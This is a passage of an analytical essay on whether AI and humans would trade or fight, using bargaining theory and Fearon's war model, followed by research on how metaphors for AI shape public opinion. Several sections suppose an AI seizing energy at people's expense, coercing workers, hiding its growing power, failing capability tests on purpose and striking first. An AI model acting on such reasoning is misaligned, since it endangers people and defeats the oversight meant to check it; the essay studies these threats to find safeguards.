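Salib and Goldstein recognise this limit and argue that much depends on what the AI is short of. An AI short of energy would have reason to seize the world's power supply and let people starve, because people need energy too. An AI short of advanced chips might pay people to look after its servers, since people don't need those chips to live and the AI could put its own chips to better use. They add that a very capable AI might solve an energy shortage by inventing fusion reactors.

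That could happen, but a very capable AI would also try to make more chips, and each new chip needs power. For human work to stay valuable, chips would have to remain scarcer than energy and land indefinitely.

People who own land or shares could live on the income from them instead of wages. Their safety would depend on the AI respecting their property, because it would no longer need their work. An AI that bought the land could stop paying rent, and Salib and Goldstein accept that trade in resources protects people only until they have sold the resources.

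### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, disagrees with the usual explanation that ants are too weak and stupid to have anything to offer. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, look for leaks behind walls and chase other insects off crops, and people can't get these services by robbing them.

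Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if it were sugar. She guesses that the colony could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria's floor every day for $5, less than a human cleaner would charge. But nobody can explain the deal to the ants, who may also be unable to remember an agreement for five minutes. People and ants would both gain if people could tell the ants that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey. AI systems and people can talk to each other, so they would not face this obstacle.

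Grace is right that power alone doesn't rule out trade. But she concedes that people may one day be less useful to AI than ants could be to people, since ants can do many things that people can't. A commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war*, a forum post by Goldstein, objected that learning to negotiate would solve only a small part of the ants' survival problem. If somebody wanted to build a car park on the site of a colony that could bargain, they would pay the colony to move only if that cost less than poisoning it.

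Communication can also make force more useful. People can't enslave ants because they can't give them orders, but slave owners could make threats that their victims understood. An AI that could talk to people could pay them to work, or threaten them until they worked for nothing. Grace's argument therefore shows that trade would be possible, but whether the AI chose trade or coercion would still depend on which took fewer resources.

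### How long would people stay useful?

The biophysicist Gregory Stock thinks a superintelligent AI would not need to get rid of us. In an extract from his 2026 book, *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, he points out that people are already working long hours to build power stations, chip factories and data centres for AI. If an AI wanted servants, he writes, it could hardly find better or cheaper ones. He also argues that AI would have little reason to compete for the Earth, because machines do best in a cold vacuum and space has plenty of room.

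Stock is right about the present. No AI system can currently mine its own metals or make its own chips, and one that killed everyone now would soon stop working. His argument about space is weaker. A vacuum is a good insulator, so computers there need large radiators to get rid of heat, and an AI would need mines and factories on Earth before it could build much elsewhere.

Stock's own account of how an AI might get rid of humanity also undermines the claim that we are too useful to destroy. The AI waits for a century while people build robots and train them to do everything humans do. Then it switches itself off, leaving the people who have come to depend on it helpless. Stock doesn't believe this will happen. But in his story, people's most valuable service to the AI is building their own replacements, and robotics companies are already trying to do that.

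Being useful to an AI would also protect some people much better than others. Mining, energy and chip-making employ roughly 100 million of the world's 8 billion people. An AI that needed those workers would have a reason to keep alive both them and the people who supported them, but not everyone else.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines the hope that humans will stay needed by using bargaining theory. In the standard solution, due to the mathematician John Nash, two parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. When they can divide the benefits freely, this means that each gets its fallback plus half of whatever the deal adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans and AI can produce 10 together:

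| AI's fallback | Humans' fallback | What the deal adds | AI gets | Humans get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The AI's fallback rises as robots take over jobs that only people could do. Humans lose most of their share well before they become useless, even if nobody attacks them. The table also favors humans by setting their fallback at 1, which assumes that the AI leaves them the land and energy to live on. It might not do that once a deal with them would add nothing.

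How fast people would move down the table depends more on progress in robots than in chatbots. An AI could become brilliant at science while robots still struggled to repair pipes, which would keep human work valuable for longer. But the same AI might also help engineers build better robots. An aligned AI might, as Stock hopes, look after people even after they stopped being useful to it.

### When could a growing AI make a believable promise?

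Humans and AI might fight even if both would gain from peace. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon tried to explain why states do this. War is destructive, so there should usually be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon found two good explanations for why states fail to reach one, which are that they have private information and that they can't commit to a deal. He found a third explanation, that the stakes can't be divided, weaker.

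In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war between humans and an AI would destroy a fifth of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each could therefore expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any settlement that gave the AI between 40 and 60 per cent.

Now suppose that humans and the AI each believe they have a 75 per cent chance of winning. Each expects to get 60 per cent of the resources by fighting, and no settlement can give both that much. They could avoid this impasse by comparing what they know, but each has an incentive to bluff. An AI that planned to win by exploiting a flaw in the power grid could not prove its strength without revealing the flaw, which people would then repair.

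Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), expects this problem to be especially severe with AI, because its abilities are hard to measure and people can't easily see how it works. Better tests would help, but an AI that gained from hiding its abilities might fail them on purpose.

A shift in power can cause a war even if both sides know everything. Suppose the AI has a 20 per cent chance of winning a war this year and will have a 90 per cent chance next year, and that a war still destroys a fifth of the resources. Humans can expect 64 per cent of the resources if they attack now (0.8 × 0.8). The AI could offer them 70 per cent to leave it alone, but next year it could expect 72 per cent from a war, so it would no longer accept a settlement that left humans with more than 28 per cent. Humans therefore can't rely on the offer, even if it is sincere today, and have a reason to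 attack now. The AI can foresee this, which gives it a reason to hide its growth or strike first.

Talking would not solve this. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) makes the same point about the prisoner's dilemma: the players already understand each other perfectly, so what they need is a way to bind themselves. Several methods might work for an AI:

- **Slower growth.** In the example, humans would have no reason to attack if the AI's chance of winning rose no higher than 45 per cent. It could then expect 36 per cent from a war, which leaves 64 per cent for humans. Goldstein proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities, and Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to improve or copy themselves freely.
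- **A lasting penalty.** Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. If this reduced the value of victory by 70 per cent, an AI with a 90 per cent chance of winning could expect only about 22 per cent from a war instead of 72 per cent. But the system would have to work against an opponent clever enough to disable it, and a false alarm would be very expensive.
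- **Commitments in software.** *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents could serve as commitment devices, carrying out an agreement whenever its conditions are met. It warns that the same ability brings new risks, and an agent that can bind itself to a promise can presumably bind itself to a threat as well. People would also need to check that the agent was really bound, which is hard with a neural network that nobody fully understands.
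- **Other AI systems.** *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AI systems property rights and argues that they would remain loyal to the arrangement partly because it protected them from each other. But they could keep rules that protected only AI systems, just as European colonists often respected one another's titles to land they had taken from Native Americans.

Slower growth seems the most promising, because people can start on it while they are still stronger than the AI. The other three have to keep working after the AI becomes stronger.

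Indivisible stakes are less of a problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post about conflict between states, follows Fearon in arguing that rivals can usually compromise on other issues or draw lots. Humans and AI could easily divide computing time. Control of the off switch is harder to divide, and drawing lots for it would create another commitment problem, because the loser would have to be trusted to accept the result.

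Humans would have to make believable promises too. A legislature that granted AI systems property rights could repeal them, and would be most tempted to do so while the systems were still weak. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting rights early, when humans could still take everything an AI produces. Giving up some of the profit would be costly, so it would be better evidence of good faith than a promise alone. However, if the AI's power then grew as it does in the example, humans would still not know whether they could trust it.

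## Whether the comparisons change public opinion

Maas argued that analogies make some remedies look more natural than others. If so, people who hear AI described as a predator should favour different policies from people who hear it described as a germ. Psychologists have tested a very similar idea with crime instead of AI.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, began by asking 28 people what a city should do about a real wild beast or a real virus. Those who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it, while those who imagined the virus wanted to find its source, develop a vaccine and teach residents better hygiene.

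The researchers then gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. When the researchers asked what Addison should do, 74 per cent of the beast group suggested enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56 per cent of the virus group. The rest of each group suggested social reform, such as reducing poverty or improving schools.

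A second experiment, with 253 American adults recruited online, changed only one word in the first sentence, "beast" or "virus". Of those who read "beast", 71 per cent favoured enforcement, compared with 54 per cent of those who read "virus". In a third experiment, people gave a synonym for one of the two words and then read the report without either. Their answers did not differ, so having the word in mind was not enough. The metaphor's position also mattered. When it came first, 40 per cent of the beast group and 22 per cent of the virus group chose to learn more about police and prisons instead of schools and the economy, but it had no effect when it came last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by changing how people understand what they read after it.

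Hardly anyone noticed this influence. When the researchers asked the students which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3 per cent chose the metaphor, and most chose the crime figures. Asking people whether a comparison has changed their mind about AI would therefore be a poor way to find out.

### The dispute over the replication

*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four more experiments, which added a version that called crime just a "problem". The experiments also tested whether the metaphor's effect depended on later phrases that suit both a beast and a virus, such as "defense systems have weakened", by removing these phrases for half of the readers. Readers ranked five policies from a list instead of suggesting their own.

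None of the four experiments found an effect of the metaphor, even though the last had 1,026 readers. But in the first two, which measured people's preferences before and after reading, the report increased support for enforcement whichever version people read. On a scale from 0 for reform to 2 for enforcement, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States.

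Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), where they blamed one of the five policies, which combined neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach. In 2011, 35 people had given it an average rating of 59 on a scale from 0 for reform to 100 for enforcement. In 2014, 242 people gave it an average of 37. Steen and colleagues had followed the earlier studies in counting it as enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform and reanalysed the part of the fourth experiment that used their original text. They also ran two new experiments. In the second, people could choose only between more police patrols and better schools.

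The table gives the percentage of readers who put enforcement first. Some of the figures for 2014 and 2015 follow from the published counts and differences:

| Experiment | Readers | After "beast" | After "virus" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several metaphorical phrases | 455 | 73.6 | 56.5 | 17.1 |
| The same, one word | 246 | 70.8 | 54.1 | 16.7 |
| Steen and colleagues, fourth experiment, original text | 350 | 51.7 | 58.1 | −6.5 |
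| The same, with neighbourhood watch as reform | 350 | 26.4 | 21.5 | 4.9 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, five policies, with neighbourhood watch as reform | 526 | 39.6 | 34.5 | 5.1 |
| The same, two policies | 521 | 61.0 | 53.4 | 7.6 |

Reclassifying a single policy reverses the result, which looks suspicious, although Thibodeau and Boroditsky had already remarked in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) that this policy was less clearly enforcement than the others. The last row is better evidence because nobody disputes which of its two policies is enforcement. But the effect is less than half as large as in 2011, and a difference at least this big would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time if the metaphor had no effect. In 2011 the researchers reported that metaphors could make more difference than party loyalty, but in the 2015 experiment Republicans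 and Democrats were 22 points apart, almost three times the difference between beast and virus.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also doubt that "problem" is a neutral word to compare with "beast", because swapping one for the other changes how vivid and alarming the sentence is. Anyone who tests comparisons for AI will face the same difficulty. If "AI is an invader" frightens people more than "AI is a risk", they may be reacting to the stronger wording rather than reasoning about invasions.

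### What 91 experiments found

Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 experiments with 34,783 participants. Each experiment had to compare a metaphorical message on a political subject with a non-metaphorical one. This criterion excluded the original crime study, which had no non-metaphorical version, but not the four experiments by Steen and colleagues.

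Brugman and colleagues measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. To show what the results could mean in practice, suppose that half of the people who read a plain message support a policy. If support follows a bell curve, the last column gives the share who would support it after reading the metaphorical message:

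| Type of effect | d | Support, starting from 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.11 | 54 per cent |
| Effects on beliefs, such as how serious a threat is | 0.29 | 61 per cent |
| Effects on attitudes, such as which policy people prefer | 0.10 | 54 per cent |
| Metaphorical words | 0.04 | 52 per cent |
| Metaphorical concepts | 0.22 | 59 per cent |

They found no reliable effect on what people intended to do. The true effects may be slightly smaller than estimated, because estimates tended to be larger in small studies, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. The average effect was 0.13 in journal articles and 0.05 elsewhere, although that difference could be due to chance.

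The last two rows distinguish metaphorical words from metaphorical concepts. A news story that says a candidate is "under fire" uses metaphorical words. Brugman and colleagues count a story about how candidates manoeuvre to win votes as a metaphorical concept, because it treats an election as a military campaign even if it contains no military words. A headline that calls AI a beast uses a metaphorical word, while Hendrycks's long argument from natural selection is closer to a metaphorical concept. The larger effect of concepts suggests that extended comparisons will persuade people more than labels. But a story about tactics also contains different facts from a story about policies, and those facts may explain part of the larger effect.

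Stone expects metaphors to be especially influential in debates about AI, because AI is complex and many people are unfamiliar with it and anxious about it. Steen and colleagues offer some support for this by suggesting that readers may not have needed a metaphor to understand something as familiar as crime. But Brugman and colleagues found that metaphorical concepts had only about half as much effect on subjects related to science and education as on other subjects. AI has also become much more familiar, and people who have followed the incidents of 2026 may already have firm opinions.

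### War on climate change and extreme words about migrants

Military metaphors can make a threat seem more urgent. Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017), in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, had people read a short news article that described American efforts to cut carbon emissions as a war, as a race, or without a metaphor. About 3,000 Americans took part, according to The Conversation. Readers of the war version saw more urgency and risk than readers of the race version, and were more willing to change their behaviour, including by saving energy. Readers of the plain version tended to be in between, so part of the difference may come from the race metaphor making people less concerned.

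People who feel more urgency about climate change mostly want to cut emissions faster, but urgency about AI could lead people to support either a pause or a faster arms programme. In a later article, *War metaphors in public discourse* (2018), Flusberg and colleagues warn against general claims that war metaphors are useful or harmful, because their effects depend on the context.

Extreme metaphors may not work as intended. In *Animals vs. Armies*, Hart (2021) tested metaphors that portray immigrants as animals or as an invading army, which he calls extreme because they are obviously metaphorical and inflammatory. The results contradicted his predictions, and his subtitle refers to "resistance to extreme metaphors". Readers may distrust a writer who is visibly trying to alarm them. They might resist less when the target is a machine, since calling an AI system a parasite insults no one, but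 they could still find the comparison melodramatic.

This matters because much of what scholars say about the power of political metaphors comes from analysing texts rather than testing how metaphors affect readers. A review of 109 studies, *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), found that scholars who analyse texts typically study more negative and extreme metaphors than those who run experiments. The predator, the parasite and the invader are about as extreme as the metaphors in Hart's study, so results for milder metaphors may not apply to them.

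Researchers can also study how people use such metaphors outside experiments. Mendelsohn and Budak (2025) used language models to find seven kinds of metaphor, including animals, parasites and war, in more than 400,000 tweets about immigration (University of Michigan School of Information [UMSI], 2025). Users shared tweets with creature metaphors more than other tweets, especially when liberals had written them. But people share tweets for many reasons, including outrage, so this doesn't show that the metaphors persuade them.

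### How Americans describe AI

The largest collection of AI metaphors discussed here comes from the public. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) recruited 12,933 Americans through the survey platform Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024, about 1,000 in each of twelve months. They asked each person to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …" with the best metaphor for how AI works. They disabled copying and pasting, and discarded 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's. The final collection had about 11,800 answers.

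Software sorted the answers by meaning, and the researchers merged the results into 20 groups. The largest were these:

- tool, 10 per cent
- brain, 10 per cent
- search engine, 9 per cent
- assistant, 8 per cent
- robot, 8 per cent
- computer, 7 per cent

None of the 20 groups was a predator, a parasite or an invader. The closest were animals (2 per cent), mostly pets and dogs in training, and life forms that can spread and perhaps escape human control (2 per cent). One person compared AI to a "tame wolf". A further 4 per cent chose a child, but usually because of how children learn, not because a child is an heir. The smallest group (0.5 per cent) was the thief, who takes people's work and jobs.

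Most Americans thus seem not to have been thinking of AI in terms of any of the comparisons in this debate, at least up to 2024. But the question was about how AI works, which leads people to think of engines and libraries. A question about what AI might do to humanity could have drawn many more comparisons to invaders.

Metaphors comparing AI to teachers, friends and assistants became more common over the period, while those comparing it to computers and search engines became rarer. Cheng and colleagues also used language models to score how human, warm and competent each metaphor made AI seem. Human-likeness rose by 34 per cent and warmth by 41 per cent, while competence fell by 8 per cent. The scores are crude, however. The software rated "It grinds my gears" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold.

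People's metaphors also helped to predict their attitudes. Age, gender, race, the date and how often people used AI explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust and 10 per cent of the variation in willingness to adopt AI. Adding the metaphors and their scores raised these figures to 21 and 18 per cent. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less.

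This is only an association. Calling AI a thief might make people distrust it, but people who already distrust it are also more likely to call it a thief. An illustrator who has lost clients to an image generator has reason both to distrust AI and to call it a thief. To separate these explanations, researchers have to assign metaphors to people at random, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky did. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research that found people prefer AI assistants described with metaphors that suggest less competence. That finding is useful to companies designing a product, but it doesn't show whether comparing AI to an invader or a parasite would change anyone's view of the danger.

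### Which policies each comparison might favour

The survey about real beasts and viruses suggests a way to predict how each comparison would affect opinion, by asking what people would do about the real thing and then finding the most similar AI policy. The predictions below are inferences. Only the answers about beasts and viruses come from a survey, and those were used to make predictions about crime, not AI.

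| Comparison | What people might do about the real thing | What they might support for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predator | Cage it or kill it | Containment: sealed test sites, reliable off switches, no release of dangerous models |
| Rival species | Limit its numbers and protect their own land | Limits on data centres and on the land and electricity they use |
| Pathogen or parasite | Trace its source, vaccinate and wash their hands | Hygiene: incident reports, clean training data, warnings to users |
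| Alien invader | Guard the borders and find allies | Border defence: bans on foreign models, chip controls, an alliance against AI |
| Enemy army | Attack before it is ready | A first strike: shutting down or destroying data centres while people still can |
| Successor | Bring it up well and then step aside | Handover: good values, legal rights and a growing share of decisions |

Some of these predictions are firmer than others. In 2014 Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked people to match crime policies to the metaphors of crime as a beast and crime as a virus. People agreed much more about which policies fit the beast than about which fit the virus, perhaps because we also talk of fighting viruses. Comparing AI to a parasite could be just as ambiguous, since some people would want to protect the users and others would want to destroy whatever was infecting them.

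The predator and pathogen analogies might also lead to different decisions about secrecy. Thibodeau and Boroditsky recount a case, from the criminal justice scholar George Kelling, in which police hunted a serial rapist for 15 months while he attacked 11 girls. The police kept what they knew secret so they could set traps for him, although a warning might have prevented some of the attacks. Kelling blamed the secrecy partly on the idea of police work as a hunt. A company that thinks of a misbehaving AI agent as prey might likewise keep an incident quiet while it investigates, whereas one that thinks of the incident as an outbreak would warn other companies early. However, both police and companies have other reasons for secrecy.

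People also don't always draw the obvious conclusion from their own comparison. Geoffrey Hinton has compared AI to an invasion fleet, yet he wants developers to give it something like maternal instincts. Several of the policies fit more than one comparison. People who fear AI as a predator, a rival or an army could all support a pause in development for much the same reasons, so a survey that asked only about a pause might find no difference between them.

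### An experiment that could settle the matter

A good experiment would have to separate the effects of hearing that AI is dangerous, learning how it might do harm, and reading the comparison itself. In the first two experiments by Steen and colleagues, reading about rising crime changed people's preferences whichever word described the crime. An article about an AI invasion might likewise raise support for regulation only because it is alarming.

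Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of seven short articles about AI. One would mention no danger. The other six would form three pairs, one for each comparison: predator, parasite and invader. Both articles in a pair would describe the same mechanism and facts, but only one would make the comparison. For example, both parasite articles would explain that a text can spread by getting chatbot users to keep posting, even if this harms them, and one would add that parasites spread in a similar way.

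The result would depend on which articles differed:

- If the article with the comparison changed opinion more than its partner, the comparison itself would be persuasive.
- If both changed opinion equally, and differently from the other pairs, the mechanism would matter and the comparison would add nothing.
- If all six had the same effect, the news that AI is dangerous would be enough.
- If the comparison did worse than its partner, readers would be resisting it.

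The experiment would need about 1,700 readers per article to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.11, the average that Brugman and colleagues found, with a correction for testing three pairs. That makes about 12,000 in all, slightly fewer than Cheng and colleagues recruited. Showing that one comparison adds 0.11 more than another does would take about twice as many. Detecting an effect of only 0.04, the average for metaphorical words, would take more than 90,000, so the articles should develop each comparison over several paragraphs instead of relying on a single word.

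Before the experiment, a separate group should decide which policies fit which comparison, and the researchers should publish this classification before they see any results. That would prevent another argument like the one over neighbourhood watch. Another group should rate how vivid and how frightening the articles are, so that the researchers can rewrite any pair that differs too much on either.

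Readers would then estimate the danger and rank a list of policies that includes the same number for each comparison. People can state an opinion without giving anything up, so readers could also divide a small payment between charities that campaign for different policies. Finally, they could choose what to read next. In the crime experiments, people who read crime described as a beast looked for more information about police and prisons, which might have strengthened their first impression.

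The researchers should question everyone again a month later, since a change of opinion that disappears within days would hardly affect an election. They could also send some participants a new article every week for two months. People who follow the news see these comparisons repeatedly, and an effect that is tiny after one article could grow or fade with repetition.
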